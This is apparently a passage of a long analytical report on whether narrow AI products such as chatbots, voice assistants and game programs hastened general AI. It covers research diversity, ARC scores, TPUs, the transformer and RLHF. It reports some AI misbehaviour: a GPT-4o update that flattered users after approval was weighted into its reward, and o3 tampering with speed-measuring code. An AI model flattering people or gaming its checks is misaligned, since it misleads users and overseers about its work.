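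His technical objection is that errors accumulate, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on those before it. If every piece had an independent 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, the model would produce 10,000 pieces without a fatal mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. But a model that checks its work can recover from most mistakes, so the chances do not multiply in this way. Models now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

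### The end of open publication

Until about 2022, companies published much of their best AI research. Klinger and colleagues list several reasons for this. Publishing helped a company recruit scientists, and rivals could not fully exploit its ideas without its data and infrastructure. The technology giants also worked in neighbouring markets and did not compete very directly.

ChatGPT put several AI labs in the same market. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. In Patel's interview with Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, Knoop said Google had been similarly silent about how its Gemini model handled long documents. He thought the labs were betting that one of them would make the next breakthrough alone, although open sharing had produced the transformer, the design behind all these models. Chollet added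 that the big labs had tried his test, done badly and published nothing. When labs don't publish their failed experiments, other researchers may waste time repeating them.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it was trained. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, for anyone to download, with a paper describing its training method. Other secrets may last longer if no capable rival wants to publish, and it helped DeepSeek to know that the idea worked. Still, a delay of a few months for each major idea would be far short of five years, unless many ideas each depended on the one before.

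### Racing and lock-in

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) uses the example of a pandemic to explain why companies might choose the wrong project even when they know a better one. A vaccine is worth 10 if there is no drug yet, and a drug is worth 6 if there is no vaccine yet. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because there is less illness left to prevent or treat. Society gains 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine comes first and 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug does.

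Suppose a firm working alone would need ten years on average to invent the vaccine and five to invent the drug. Each year of effort then offers an immediate reward of 1.0 for the vaccine and 1.2 for the drug. A single firm knows it will eventually collect both rewards, so it cares about the order. A firm with many rivals will probably lose the second race, so it pursues the quicker reward. In the model with a 5% annual discount rate, one or two firms would work on the vaccine first, but with three firms, each would gain by switching to the drug.

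Larger rewards worsen the bias towards quick, easy projects because they attract more firms. On this account, the boom after ChatGPT could have increased AI research while pushing it towards whatever companies could sell soonest. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, also find the opposite error, in which firms choose difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value. A lab that expects to own the first general system might neglect easier and more useful work.

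Bryan and colleagues tested the racing model on drug companies' choices in the first half of 2020. They estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on Covid-19 vaccines if a planner had been maximising the benefit to society. Most of the gap disappeared when they assumed that firms would earn the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore explained only a small part of the gap, and the rest arose because vaccine makers can't collect that full value. The owner of a general AI might have less of this problem, since it could sell the AI's work in almost every industry.

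The model also assumes that the quick invention makes the slow one less valuable. If the quick invention helps firms make the slow one, as a language model might help researchers build general AI, a race towards the quick one could bring the slow one sooner.

Lock-in can happen without a race. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose method A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with every further user, while method B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. The first researcher picks A, which makes A slightly better for the next researcher, so everyone picks A. After 100 users, A is worth 20. If they had all chosen B, it would be worth 38, but no individual researcher had a reason to choose B first.

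Arthur's historical examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol engine, which gained a temporary lead over steam between 1896 and 1898. Other economists dispute that layouts better than QWERTY existed. He later added, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that people who try to anticipate each other's choices can make lock-in more likely. A doctoral student who studies language models because employers will want that skill is anticipating choices in this way.

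AI research differs from Arthur's model, in which users choose once and never switch, because a lab can switch methods or try several at once. Arthur also notes that competing technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out. Something similar happened in 2024, when labs that were seeing smaller gains from scaling up pre-training moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning.

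### Measuring whether research has narrowed

The best-known test of the crowding-out premise comes from Klinger and colleagues. They collected 1.84 million scientific preprints (papers posted online before formal review) up to August 2020. They picked out the papers on AI and used software to sort their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

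AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying in about 2017, on measures that account for the number of papers on each topic. This timing fits poorly with Chollet's account, because the change came five years before ChatGPT. Diversity also stalled rather than fell, and the number of AI papers was growing so quickly that a minority topic with a constant share would still have gained papers every year.

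Klinger and colleagues compared papers that had a company author with papers that did not. They drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group so that the larger group would not look more diverse because of its size. Papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. They more often covered language, computer vision, recommendations, advertising and software for AI chips, while the other papers more often covered medicine, ethics, law and methods outside deep learning.

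The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them in 18 versions of a calculation that adjusted for how many papers each had published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 versions, but the result was clearly distinguishable from chance in only five. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Prestige, or the wish to work on whatever is succeeding, may therefore narrow research as much as commerce does.

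These measures also treat every topic alike. Papers on hospital scans and AI law make the field more diverse, but few people think such work is a route to general AI. Testing Chollet's claim would require counting serious attempts at general AI that do not use language models, which Klinger and colleagues did not do.

A more recent study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), suggests that computer science has narrowed since ChatGPT. It measures how much vocabulary differs between papers within each field. After 2022, this diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics, while computer science concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. The study does not separate companies from universities, so it cannot show whether commerce caused the narrowing.

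University researchers have partly adapted by doing different work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that academics working without industry partners produce a smaller share of the papers on topics that need more computing power, and have moved to cheaper research and to studies of models that companies have released. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) similarly describes universities concentrating on efficiency, robustness and theory while companies work on large-scale deployment. High costs can preserve some variety, because they push academics away from the method everyone else is using. But *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that 70% of new doctoral graduates go straight into industry, which leaves fewer people to do this different work. *Structural shifts in institutional participation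 and collaboration* (2026) finds that academics and companies also write fewer papers together than expected, though this doesn't show whether their topics are diverging.

ChatGPT ended some lines of research. In an interview reproduced in *Mo Putera's Shortform*, the language researcher R. Thomas McCoy said it had eliminated "entire types of research, not just specific projects". Much of this work consisted of separate systems for separate language tasks, and researchers abandoned it because one general model could now do those tasks. This kind of narrowing probably saved time in developing general AI.

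### Testing the dead-end premise

Chollet's view of language models can be tested with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids that he published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is meant to have a new rule, so memorised answers should not help. Chollet reported that ordinary people scored about 85%.

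Chollet thought language models failed at ARC because they could only retrieve stored patterns. He said in the interview with Patel that they could decode ciphers that shift each letter by three or five places, which are common online, but not one that shifts each letter by nine. The best ARC result at the time, 35%, came from a small language model that Jack Cole trained on millions of similar puzzles. Cole's system also adjusted the model to each new puzzle before answering, and without that step it would have scored 1% or 2%. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. Asked whether such a score would put the field on track for general AI, he answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that the developers had not trained the model to anticipate the test.

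In an August 2024 talk, summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet was still arguing that apparent progress on language models' weak points came from superficial fixes. Four months later, OpenAI's o3 scored above 80% on the ARC benchmark. ARC's makers have since released two harder versions. The third version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

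| Version of ARC | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | June 2024 | Cole's adapted small model | 35% |
| First | December 2024 | OpenAI o3, early version | 76%, or 88% with about 170 times the compute |
| Second | Spring 2025 | OpenAI o3 | about 3% |
| Second | December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| Second | February 2026 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| Third | March 2026, at launch | Best general model tested | under 1% |

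The scores don't quite meet Chollet's condition, since OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. The fall from 88% to 3% shows that success on one version did not carry over to the next, but language-model systems went from 3% to 85% on the second version in less than a year. The launch result for the third version predates GPT-6 and its rivals, so it doesn't show what they can do.

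Chollet was right that larger pre-training runs would not be enough. GPT-4.5, an enormous model without the new reasoning training, solved only about a tenth of the original puzzles. Patel had told him that people who favoured scaling thought developers could fairly easily add the missing ability to a large language model. Chollet replied that this ability was "everything". OpenAI, which he blamed for the setback, then supplied much of what he thought was missing by building on a language model. It released o1, its first model with the reasoning training, three months after the interview.

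Language-model systems have since gone well beyond puzzles. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026 such systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Voss and Jovanović's 2023 claim that language models fundamentally lack robust reasoning is no longer tenable.

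They also objected that general AI would need to learn continuously from experience, and this objection has held up better. A language model's parameters still normally stay fixed once training ends. It can keep notes and consult them later, but it does not learn a new job over several months as an employee does. Jerry Tworek's research on this problem was among the work OpenAI declined to expand before he left. If general AI needs a new method for continuous learning, OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT may have delayed it somewhat.

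For the dead-end premise to hold, work on language models would also have to be of little use to whoever finds the new method. But Voss and Jovanović themselves thought carefully checked answers from language models could be "extremely valuable" for teaching a general system about the world. Language models can also write the code for experiments on rival designs.

### Money for other approaches

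A larger research budget can support more unusual approaches even if their share of it shrinks. Suppose unusual approaches receive 10% of a $1 billion budget, or $100 million. If a successful product raises the budget to $10 billion and their share falls to 2%, they receive $200 million. If total spending quadruples in a year, they receive less money only if their share falls by more than three quarters.

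Successful products can also pay for research into other approaches. Meta's advertising business funded LeCun's research for more than a decade, including his early work on world models. His new company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1.03 billion, although it had no product and rejected the language models behind the AI boom. Investors who had seen those models succeed were evidently willing to fund an alternative. Knoop, who made his money selling software that automates office work, helped fund a prize of more than $1 million for new approaches to ARC and later founded a research company with Chollet.

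Some alternatives also cost little to try. *Less is More*, published in 2025 by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes a network with 7 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical language model has. The network repeatedly revises its answer, and it solved about 45% of the original ARC puzzles. It was trained for puzzles and can't hold a conversation, so it is a long way from general AI.

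Rising chip prices and researcher salaries reduce what larger budgets can buy. If both doubled, the $200 million in the example would buy no more than the original $100 million did. The increase is especially hard on approaches that need a large training run to be tested, because their backers have to outbid companies that already earn money from language models. A university or small company may also have the funds for a project but lose the people who understand it to a lab that pays several times as much.

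## Voice assistants: what they contributed and how the assistant form carried over

Before ChatGPT, the AI that people talked to was usually a voice assistant. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and Google released Google Assistant in 2016. Thousands of engineers worked for years on these three narrow systems. If narrow products help general research through the techniques, hardware and trained staff they leave behind, voice assistants should be among the best examples.

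### How a voice assistant handled a request

Suppose someone said, "Alexa, wake me at seven tomorrow." A small program on the device checked incoming sound for the word "Alexa". When it found a match, the device sent the recording to Amazon's computers, where a speech recogniser turned it into text. Another program matched the text to one of a fixed list of request types, called intents, in this case setting an alarm. The software then filled in the time and date, which are the details, or slots, that an alarm needs. If a slot was empty, Alexa asked a prewritten question such as "For what time?" Ordinary code then set the alarm and inserted the time into a ready-made sentence, which Alexa read out.

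Siri and Google Assistant worked in broadly the same way, with machine learning doing much of the speech recognition and sorting.

To add an ability, a developer wrote a new intent, some sample sentences, a list of slots and the code to carry out the request. By 2019 Alexa had more than 100,000 of these "skills", most of them from outside developers. But a skill for ordering pizza contained nothing that would help Alexa book a train. Each addition also made requests harder to sort, because "play Frozen" could mean the film, its songs or a game.

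Requests that combined skills were harder still. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* describes the classic Alexa as mainly handling single commands, such as playing music or checking the weather. "If my train is late, move dinner and tell Sam" requires three services in the right order, and the result from one determines what the others do. Developers could write code for a few popular combinations, but 100 skills make 4,950 possible pairs and 100,000 make about five billion. A general language model can work out the steps itself because it has learned about trains, dinners and messages from the same body of text.

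Speech recognition was the part of voice assistants most likely to be useful to general models, which also need it to hold a spoken conversation. But OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio collected from the web rather than on a voice assistant's recordings.

### From voice search to AI chips

Voice search, which let people speak a query into their phones, made a more lasting contribution by leading Google to design its own AI chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran at almost no cost on spare capacity in the company's data centres. By 2013 neural networks had made speech recognition much more accurate, but they required a great deal of computation. The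 engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres.

Google started a high-priority project to build a chip that would run trained neural networks ten times as cost-effectively as graphics chips (GPUs). Fifteen months later, it had the chip, called the tensor processing unit (TPU), working in its data centres. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding, so the designers gave the chip a grid of 65,536 small units that did only that. The units worked on short whole numbers, which need far less energy and chip space than the longer numbers developers used in training. On Google's own programs, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time.

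Google built this first TPU only to run models, and bought GPUs to train them. The second version, announced in 2017, could do both. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a large general language model, on 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs, and it has also trained its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses them for Claude. A chip project that began with a narrow product now supplies a good part of the computing power behind general models.

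Google would probably have built the chip even without voice search, though perhaps a year or two later. Other products needed it too. By July 2016, the type of network that ranked search results made up 61% of the TPUs' work, and the type that translated text made up 29%. AI developers could also use Nvidia's GPUs, as OpenAI did to train its GPT models.

The formula for lost resources gives a rough estimate of the TPU's contribution. Suppose Google would have had half as much research compute without it. If compute grows fourfold a year, Google would be six months behind. Google DeepMind had perhaps a quarter of the combined computing power of the five best-equipped developers at the end of 2025, so halving its share would remove an eighth of their total and delay the field by about five weeks. Including Anthropic's TPUs would raise the figure. But if Google had started the project two years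 later instead, most of the delay would have disappeared by now.

### From translation to the transformer

The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's general language models, came out of research on machine translation. The leading translation networks of the time were mostly recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time while updating a running summary. They could not start on a word until they had finished the one before it, so chips that can do thousands of calculations at once were partly idle.

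Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running summary and relied on a method called attention. For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

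where d is the length of each key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In "The waiter dropped the tray because he tripped", the calculation for "he" can give most of its weight to "waiter", however far apart the two words are. A computer can do this for every word in a training sentence at the same time.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on standard translation tasks, scoring each system by how closely its output matched human translations. The transformer scored higher than competing systems and took much less computation to train.

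| System | English to German | English to French | Operations to train for French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 140 billion billion |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 150 billion billion |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 billion billion |

In 2018 OpenAI created the first GPT model by taking the half of the transformer that produces text and training it to predict the next word in thousands of books.

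Siri may have played a small part in this history. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with attention, had earlier worked on a Google team that tried to answer questions directly on the search page. The journalist Steven Levy reported in *Wired* in 2024 that Google's managers became much more interested in the team's work after Apple announced Siri, because they feared losing search traffic to it.

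Google's translation service gave the company a commercial reason to pay for translation research, but universities also studied translation and used the same public test sets. Researchers would probably have worked on it even if nobody had sold a translation product or made money from ads on one.

Another route was likely here too. ConvS2S and ByteNet, another rival, already processed all the words in a sentence in parallel, although they needed more steps to connect words that were far apart. Other researchers had used attention within a single text for summarising and reading comprehension. For translation into French, ConvS2S needed about 6.5 times as much training compute as the transformer and still did slightly worse. If that ratio had held for general language models, and training compute quadrupled every year, labs without the transformer would have been about 16 months behind. The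 gap could have been wider for larger models and longer texts. But with so many people working on the problem, someone would probably have found the transformer, or something close to it, before labs fell a full 16 months behind.

### Alexa's losses

Amazon hoped Alexa would lead people to buy more from its shop, but customers mostly used it for simple things like checking the time and setting alarms. Futurism quotes a former senior employee who told the Wall Street Journal, "We worried we’ve hired 10,000 people and we’ve built a smart timer." Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars* cites the Journal's figure that Amazon lost more than $25 billion on devices from 2017 to 2021. That total includes Kindle e-readers and other products, so Alexa's own loss was smaller.

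In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT was released, Amazon was preparing to cut about 10,000 jobs, and Fortune (2022) reported that the devices division would lose the most jobs.

Alexa therefore did not pay for general research the way ChatGPT and Claude later did. Amazon's other businesses had to pay for Alexa. The losses on devices came to about five times what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They are weak evidence that narrow products divert resources from general AI, because Amazon probably would not have put the same money into general language models in 2017, when few people thought they would work.

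Some voice assistant staff moved on to general AI. In 2023 Amazon put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge of a new team building general models. Ten years of work on spoken language presumably helped, although Amazon was by then trying to catch up with companies that had never made a voice assistant.

### Rebuilding Alexa and Siri

Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025 as a general assistant completely rebuilt around large language models, instead of adding skills to the old Alexa. The models include Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, and software sends each request to whichever model offers the best balance of speed and accuracy.

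The language models could hold a conversation, but they had no built-in way to order groceries or turn on a lamp. Amazon wrote a new layer of software that let them operate tens of thousands of services and devices. It grouped these connections into what it calls "experts", which are sets of systems and instructions for particular kinds of work. If a business has no suitable connection, Alexa+ can use a website much as a person would. The narrow services remain as tools, and a general model now selects which to use and in what order.

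Alexa+ became available to all American customers in February 2026. According to Amazon (2026), people were using it more than twice as much as the old Alexa, and Modern Retail reports that they were making three times as many purchases. Both figures come from Amazon, and the early users may have been keener than most because they had asked for access. Still, general models seem to have done more than thousands of skills to turn Alexa into the shopping assistant Amazon wanted.

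Apple did try to extend its old design. In 2025 it had a working version of the new assistant that, according to 9to5Mac, added tool calling (the ability to operate other programs) to the original Siri. Mike Rockwell, who had taken over the Siri team that year, later said that this version fell short of what Apple wanted, and that the team "tore it to the ground" and started again (TechRadar, 2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had earlier said in an interview quoted by Cult of Mac that Siri was delayed because the first architecture could not reach the quality customers expected. Both men were explaining an embarrassing delay, so they had some reason to blame the old design. But Apple also had a strong incentive to keep a version that already worked, so its decision to abandon it is good evidence that the old Siri was a poor foundation.

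Apple also needed help with the replacement. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple (2026) presented the result, Siri AI, in June. It can discuss almost any topic, find a hotel booking in an old email and carry out tasks in several apps. Apple released it to the public with its new iPhone software on September 14, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026), and Apple added more languages in October. Meanwhile, Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones.

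General models have therefore influenced voice assistants more than the reverse, replacing the core of Alexa and Siri. Voice search hastened the development of a useful chip, and Siri may have drawn attention to a team with a member who later helped invent the transformer, but both would probably have had substitutes within a year or two.

The rebuilt assistants now bring in revenue for the makers of general models, but they do so as general products, not narrow ones. The amounts are also small for the industry. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. If research inputs are proportional to the world's capital spending on AI, which is near $1 trillion a year, a lasting increase of $1 billion a year would bring general AI forward by about six hours.

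### Why general models became assistants

After pre-training, a language model simply continues text. It may follow a question with another question, as on an exam paper, because that is a likely continuation. Researchers had to choose to make it an assistant that answers helpfully.

Anthropic chose the assistant form before it had a product to sell. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to build a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant to study alignment, the problem of getting AI to act in line with people's values and intentions. Most earlier alignment work had been theoretical or had used very specialised systems. They chose an assistant because users can ask it for anything that can be put into text, so it can fail in many ways that researchers can see and compare. They also hoped that practice on an assistant of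 ordinary ability would prepare them for aligning much more powerful AI.

Two of the researchers produced the assistant by writing just 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful AI, about 4,600 words in all, and putting them in front of each user's request. The model continued the pattern. None of the conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because that fitted the character. Askell and colleagues warned that a model that imitates an honest assistant may only appear honest, for example by implying that it can book a flight when it can't.

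OpenAI reached a similar form while trying to make GPT-3 more useful to paying customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. It then trained the first model further with reinforcement learning, using those predictions as the reward.

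They called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although its training included few examples of either.

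OpenAI's customers had shown little demand for a chatbot. Only 8.4% of the requests in one of InstructGPT's training sets were for chat, compared with 45.6% for generating text such as stories. At first, OpenAI's contractors had to write example instructions themselves, because GPT-3's users seldom phrased their requests that way. Once an early InstructGPT model could follow instructions, people supplied enough of them to train the next one, so OpenAI had partly created the demand it then trained its models to meet.

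Customers' requests still influenced the result. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, but the contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to both. The public tasks were mostly ones that researchers could score easily, such as classifying a text, while customers more often wanted a piece of writing or ideas.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversations in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant, and converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue. After ChatGPT succeeded, both its rivals and the older voice assistants adopted the same form. Siri AI has an app for returning to past conversations, and Alexa has a website for typed ones. Siri and Alexa may have made the idea of an AI assistant familiar, but Askell and colleagues chose the assistant form for reasons that came from alignment research and would have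 applied if neither product had existed.

### Approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update

Selling the assistant to consumers gave OpenAI a new source of feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

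OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight given to each score affects how the model behaves. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

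Changing the weights in a reward can make a model more likely to flatter people. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 90% of the reward and approval for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If quality counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Training then makes flattering answers more likely, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

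Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its managers gave more weight to the favourable figures. They later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

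The episode is good evidence that consumer feedback can change a general model's character within a single update. It does not show that a consumer market always rewards flattery, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after watching how people used it and reading their reactions. People may enjoy a flattering answer and still dislike an assistant that flatters them every day. OpenAI promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. Milder flattery would be harder to notice, though, and could persist much longer.

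### Agents that work unattended

Businesses tend to want finished work more than pleasant conversation. In his interview with Kantrowitz, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI now needs feedback from real office work to develop its models further. Unlike a thumbs-up, that feedback can come from testing the work. A company that asks an agent to repair its software can check whether the program runs, however polite the agent's explanation is.

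This affects how developers train the models. Askell and colleagues found that learning from people's comparisons worked much better than imitating good examples when answers could be better or worse by degrees, as with summaries. It had no clear advantage when answers could only pass or fail, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. For pass-or-fail work, developers can use the test itself as the reward instead of human approval.

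Automatic tests can teach a model to cheat, much as consumer ratings can teach it to please its user. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had sometimes tampered with the code that measured the program's speed. Cheating may also be harder to notice, because a chatbot's user reads every reply, but the owner of an agent that works overnight may look only at the result. Such an agent has to judge when to ask for permission and when to stop, and a customer paying for uninterrupted work may prefer that it rarely does either.

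Consumers and businesses want some of the same things. Alexa+ can order a takeaway without supervision, and a manager may like an agreeable report as much as anyone. Brockman planned to combine chat, coding and web browsing in one application, so the same model would learn from both groups. But business demand probably has more effect than consumer demand on when general AI arrives. A model that can write and test software for hours without help can also run experiments for an AI lab, as Ajeya Cotra feared, while a more charming chatbot does little to speed up research.

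## Game-playing programs: what they contributed

Researchers have written game-playing programs since the 1950s, usually without planning to sell them. A game has exact rules and a clear result, and a program can easily play it millions of times. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and now runs Google DeepMind, told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life". The programs earned almost nothing, so they could bring general AI closer mainly through their techniques and the attention they attracted. Video game players also contributed by buying the kind of chips that AI researchers later used.

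### Deep Blue

A chess program looks ahead by trying its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so at some point it stops and scores the position with a formula called an evaluation function. IBM built Deep Blue to search and score positions extremely fast.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a computer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a little further and left the last few moves to the chips. Each chip could examine at least 2 million positions a second. In its longer searches during the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting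 each side's moves separately.

Deep Blue's evaluation function had more than 8,000 features, such as king safety or a rook on the seventh rank, and the engineers gave each one a weight. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they spent most of their time before the rematch redesigning and tuning this function. They added some features to correct mistakes from the first match, and others after test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

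Little of this could help with anything but chess. The circuit that generated moves was in effect a chessboard made of silicon. The features were also built into the chip, so the engineers could change the weights but had to make a new chip to add a feature. Even the more general ideas, such as how to divide a search among hundreds of processors, were of little use for training a language model.

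John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought chess research could have contributed much more. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. McCarthy wrote that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding these flies to race, the result would have been some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies". He thought chess programmers had done something similar by concentrating on winning tournaments.

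He named three abilities that human players use and that harder problems also require. First, people consider only the most promising moves. Chess programmers largely stopped trying to make their programs do this around 1969, because the programs sometimes threw out good moves. Second, people recognise that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. An early Soviet program could do this too, but later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. Third, people divide the board into parts, study each one, and then consider how the parts interact.

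McCarthy somewhat overstated how mechanical Deep Blue was. The program searched forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further than quiet ones. But his main complaint was sound, since faster chips had let programmers win without solving the problems he cared about. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing power, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine.

McCarthy also blamed the funders. In the 1970s a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, accepted that a student's chess program could help computers recognise complex patterns, but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. A company that wants publicity needs its program to win, and has little reason to prefer a general method to a specialised chip.

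### From Atari games to MuZero

DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, took almost the opposite approach. Over six years, its researchers removed one kind of built-in knowledge after another.

| System | What the developers supplied | What they had removed |
|---|---|---|
| Atari player, 2013 | Screen images, the score and a list of joystick actions | Rules and features written for each game |
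| AlphaGo, 2015 | Rules of Go, human games and some hand-made features | A hand-written evaluation function |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Rules of Go and the symmetry of its board | Human games and hand-made features |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules of chess, Go or shogi | Design choices specific to Go |
| MuZero, 2019 | Legal moves in the current position, and the results | The rules it would need to look ahead |

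The Atari player used a neural network to estimate how many future points each joystick action would lead to. Suppose it estimated 10 points for an action, which then earned 2 points and led to a situation where it estimated 11 more. Training would raise the first estimate towards a little under 13, because the method discounted later points. After millions of such corrections, the network could play by choosing the action with the highest estimate.

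DeepMind used the same general method for dozens of games without adjusting it to each one. But it trained a separate network for each game, and each network was narrow because it could play only the game it was trained on.

Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search, and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for it. AlphaGo instead used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict moves in human games, then had it play against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

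AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. A single network produced both a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. A search used these to look ahead and arrive at better move probabilities, π. When the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is large when the network mispredicted the winner, and the second is large when its suggested moves differed from the search's. The network therefore learned to suggest immediately the moves the search had found by looking ahead. The next search started from these better suggestions and found still better moves. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero played at a superhuman level.

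AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then the best specialised chess program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, some 2,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. That was close to what McCarthy had wanted, except that DeepMind used about 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the practice games. McCarthy had also thought a Go program would have to divide the board into parts. DeepMind never programmed its Go software to do this, although the networks may have learned something similar.

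MuZero could look ahead without being given the rules, because it learned to predict what mattered for choosing a move, such as the likely result and any points earned along the way. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned to play Atari games. This left a method for improving at any task that a computer can practise many times and score automatically, such as writing software that has to pass tests. Most office work cannot be practised and scored this way.

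### Human preferences, from Atari to language models

RLHF, which OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, began as a way to train a system on tasks for which nobody could write a scoring rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. They hid the game's score from the program and instead had people watch pairs of short clips of its behaviour and choose the better one.

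A second network learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward. If it gives clip A a total reward of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

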